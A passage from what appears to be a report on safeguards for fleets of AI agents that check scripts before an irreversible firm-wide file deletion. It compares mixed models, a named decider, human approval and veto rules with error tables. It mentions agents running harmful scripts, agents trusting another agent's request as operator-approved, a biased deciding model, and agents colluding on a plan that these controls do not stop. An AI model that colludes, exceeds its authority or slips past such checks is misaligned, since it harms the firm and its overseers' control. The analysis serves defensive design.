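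Reasoning was the only method that improved both resistance and receptivity, and its average gains were too small to be reliable. The gains were clear in subjects such as mathematics and physics, where a model can work out the answer, with resistance rising by 7.2 points and receptivity by 9.6. In subjects that depend on recall, neither changed reliably. On a set of very hard science questions and a set of obscure facts, reasoning raised resistance but lowered receptivity, as the other methods did. Hussain and Nielbo expect that looking something up or running a tool would help more, because it supplies evidence the model can't produce itself, but they did not test this. They used scripted peers and only one wording for each prompt.

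### Mixing models

Mixing models is meant to reduce the errors that copies of the same model share, but models from different providers also share errors. Reid and colleagues cite a comparison of more than 350 models in which two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

Switching from one model family to several would help the firm modestly. Suppose its agents sometimes all got the same reading, so that their checks had the error correlations from *SynthAVE*, 0.53 within a family and 0.34 across families. The switch would then cut the error rate of an 11-agent majority from about 20% to about 15%, still nearly twice the 8% for independent checks.

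Adding weaker models for variety can also reduce accuracy. Han and colleagues found that groups mixing GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o took longer to agree than groups using a single model, and were more accurate when most of their agents were GPT-4o.

Using a mix of models raises the chance of accidents that a single agent can cause, so a firm that does this has more reason to restrict what one agent can do alone.

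### One decider for acts nobody can undo

For an irreversible act that affects everyone, the operator can name one agent or person to decide. This prevents the least cautious agent from deciding for the whole fleet. It also avoids the volunteer's dilemma, in which each agent leaves the decision to another. But a single mistake by the decider can still affect everyone.

Suppose a single run deletes files across the whole firm, and 11 agents have each made an independent check. The table compares rules for who can start the run.

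| Who can start the run | Harmful script runs | Safe script does not run |
|---|---|---|
| Any agent whose check reads "safe" | 98% | About 1 in 560,000 |
| One decider, using only its own check | 30% | 30% |
| One decider, following the majority of the 11 | 8% | 8% |
| One decider, if at least seven checks read "safe" | 2% | 21% |
| Any agent can veto the run | About 1 in 560,000 | 98% |

If the operator names one agent to decide and that agent ignores the other checks, over-action falls greatly, but 30% of safe scripts go unused. Giving that agent the other results reduces both errors. Beyond that, a stricter rule only reduces one error by increasing the other.

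The deciding agent must also be good at weighing what others report. Han and colleagues tested deciding agents that received reports from both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o agents. GPT-4o reached the right final verdict 82% of the time and GPT-3.5 77%. As the decider, GPT-3.5 agreed with 81% of the verdicts from its own model but only 69% of those from GPT-4o, even though GPT-4o's were more accurate. A firm that mixes models to get independent checks may lose much of the benefit if the deciding agent favours reports that resemble its own reasoning.

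A human decision-maker avoids that bias but is slow. Reid and colleagues warn that agents can act faster than people can meaningfully review, so a person who must approve every step may start approving without reading. Requiring human approval only for irreversible actions limits the number of requests to review. Reid and colleagues also point out that agents tend to assume a request from another agent has the operator's approval, so the decision-maker needs to see who first asked for the run and on what evidence.

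The operator can let more agents raise an alarm than it allows to act. If one reading of a script as harmful were enough to halt the run, 98% of safe scripts would be stopped, but the operator could let any agent halt the run by quoting the faulty command. It would also need to assign an agent to look for faulty commands, because in experiments by Srinivasan and colleagues, making every coder responsible for safety did not close the gap with a single agent.

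### Which change fits which problem

The best choice depends on why the agents' choices match and on which error the firm fears more.

| Change | What it mainly acts on | What it can make worse |
|---|---|---|
| Blind first round | Observation | Delay when action is urgent |
| Evidence in the log | Observation | Confidence in errors that all the checks share |
| Fewer connections | Observation | The spread of correct warnings |
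| Stopping rule | Observation, until the threshold | Delay, if the threshold is high |
| Instructions to resist peers | Observation | Acceptance of correct warnings |
| Mixed models | Shared model | The chance that some agent acts alone |
| Named decider | The number of agents whose choice counts | The effect of that decider's mistakes |

None of these changes is designed to stop agents from agreeing on a plan. A blind round can prevent them from making a plan during the round, but they can still follow one they made earlier. A single decider could itself be part of the plan.

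One change can also undo another. A blind round of 11 agents helps the fleet only if the other 89 follow its result. If the firm also persuaded those 89 to trust their own checks over the group's, about 27 of them would run a harmful script even after the 11 had correctly judged it harmful.
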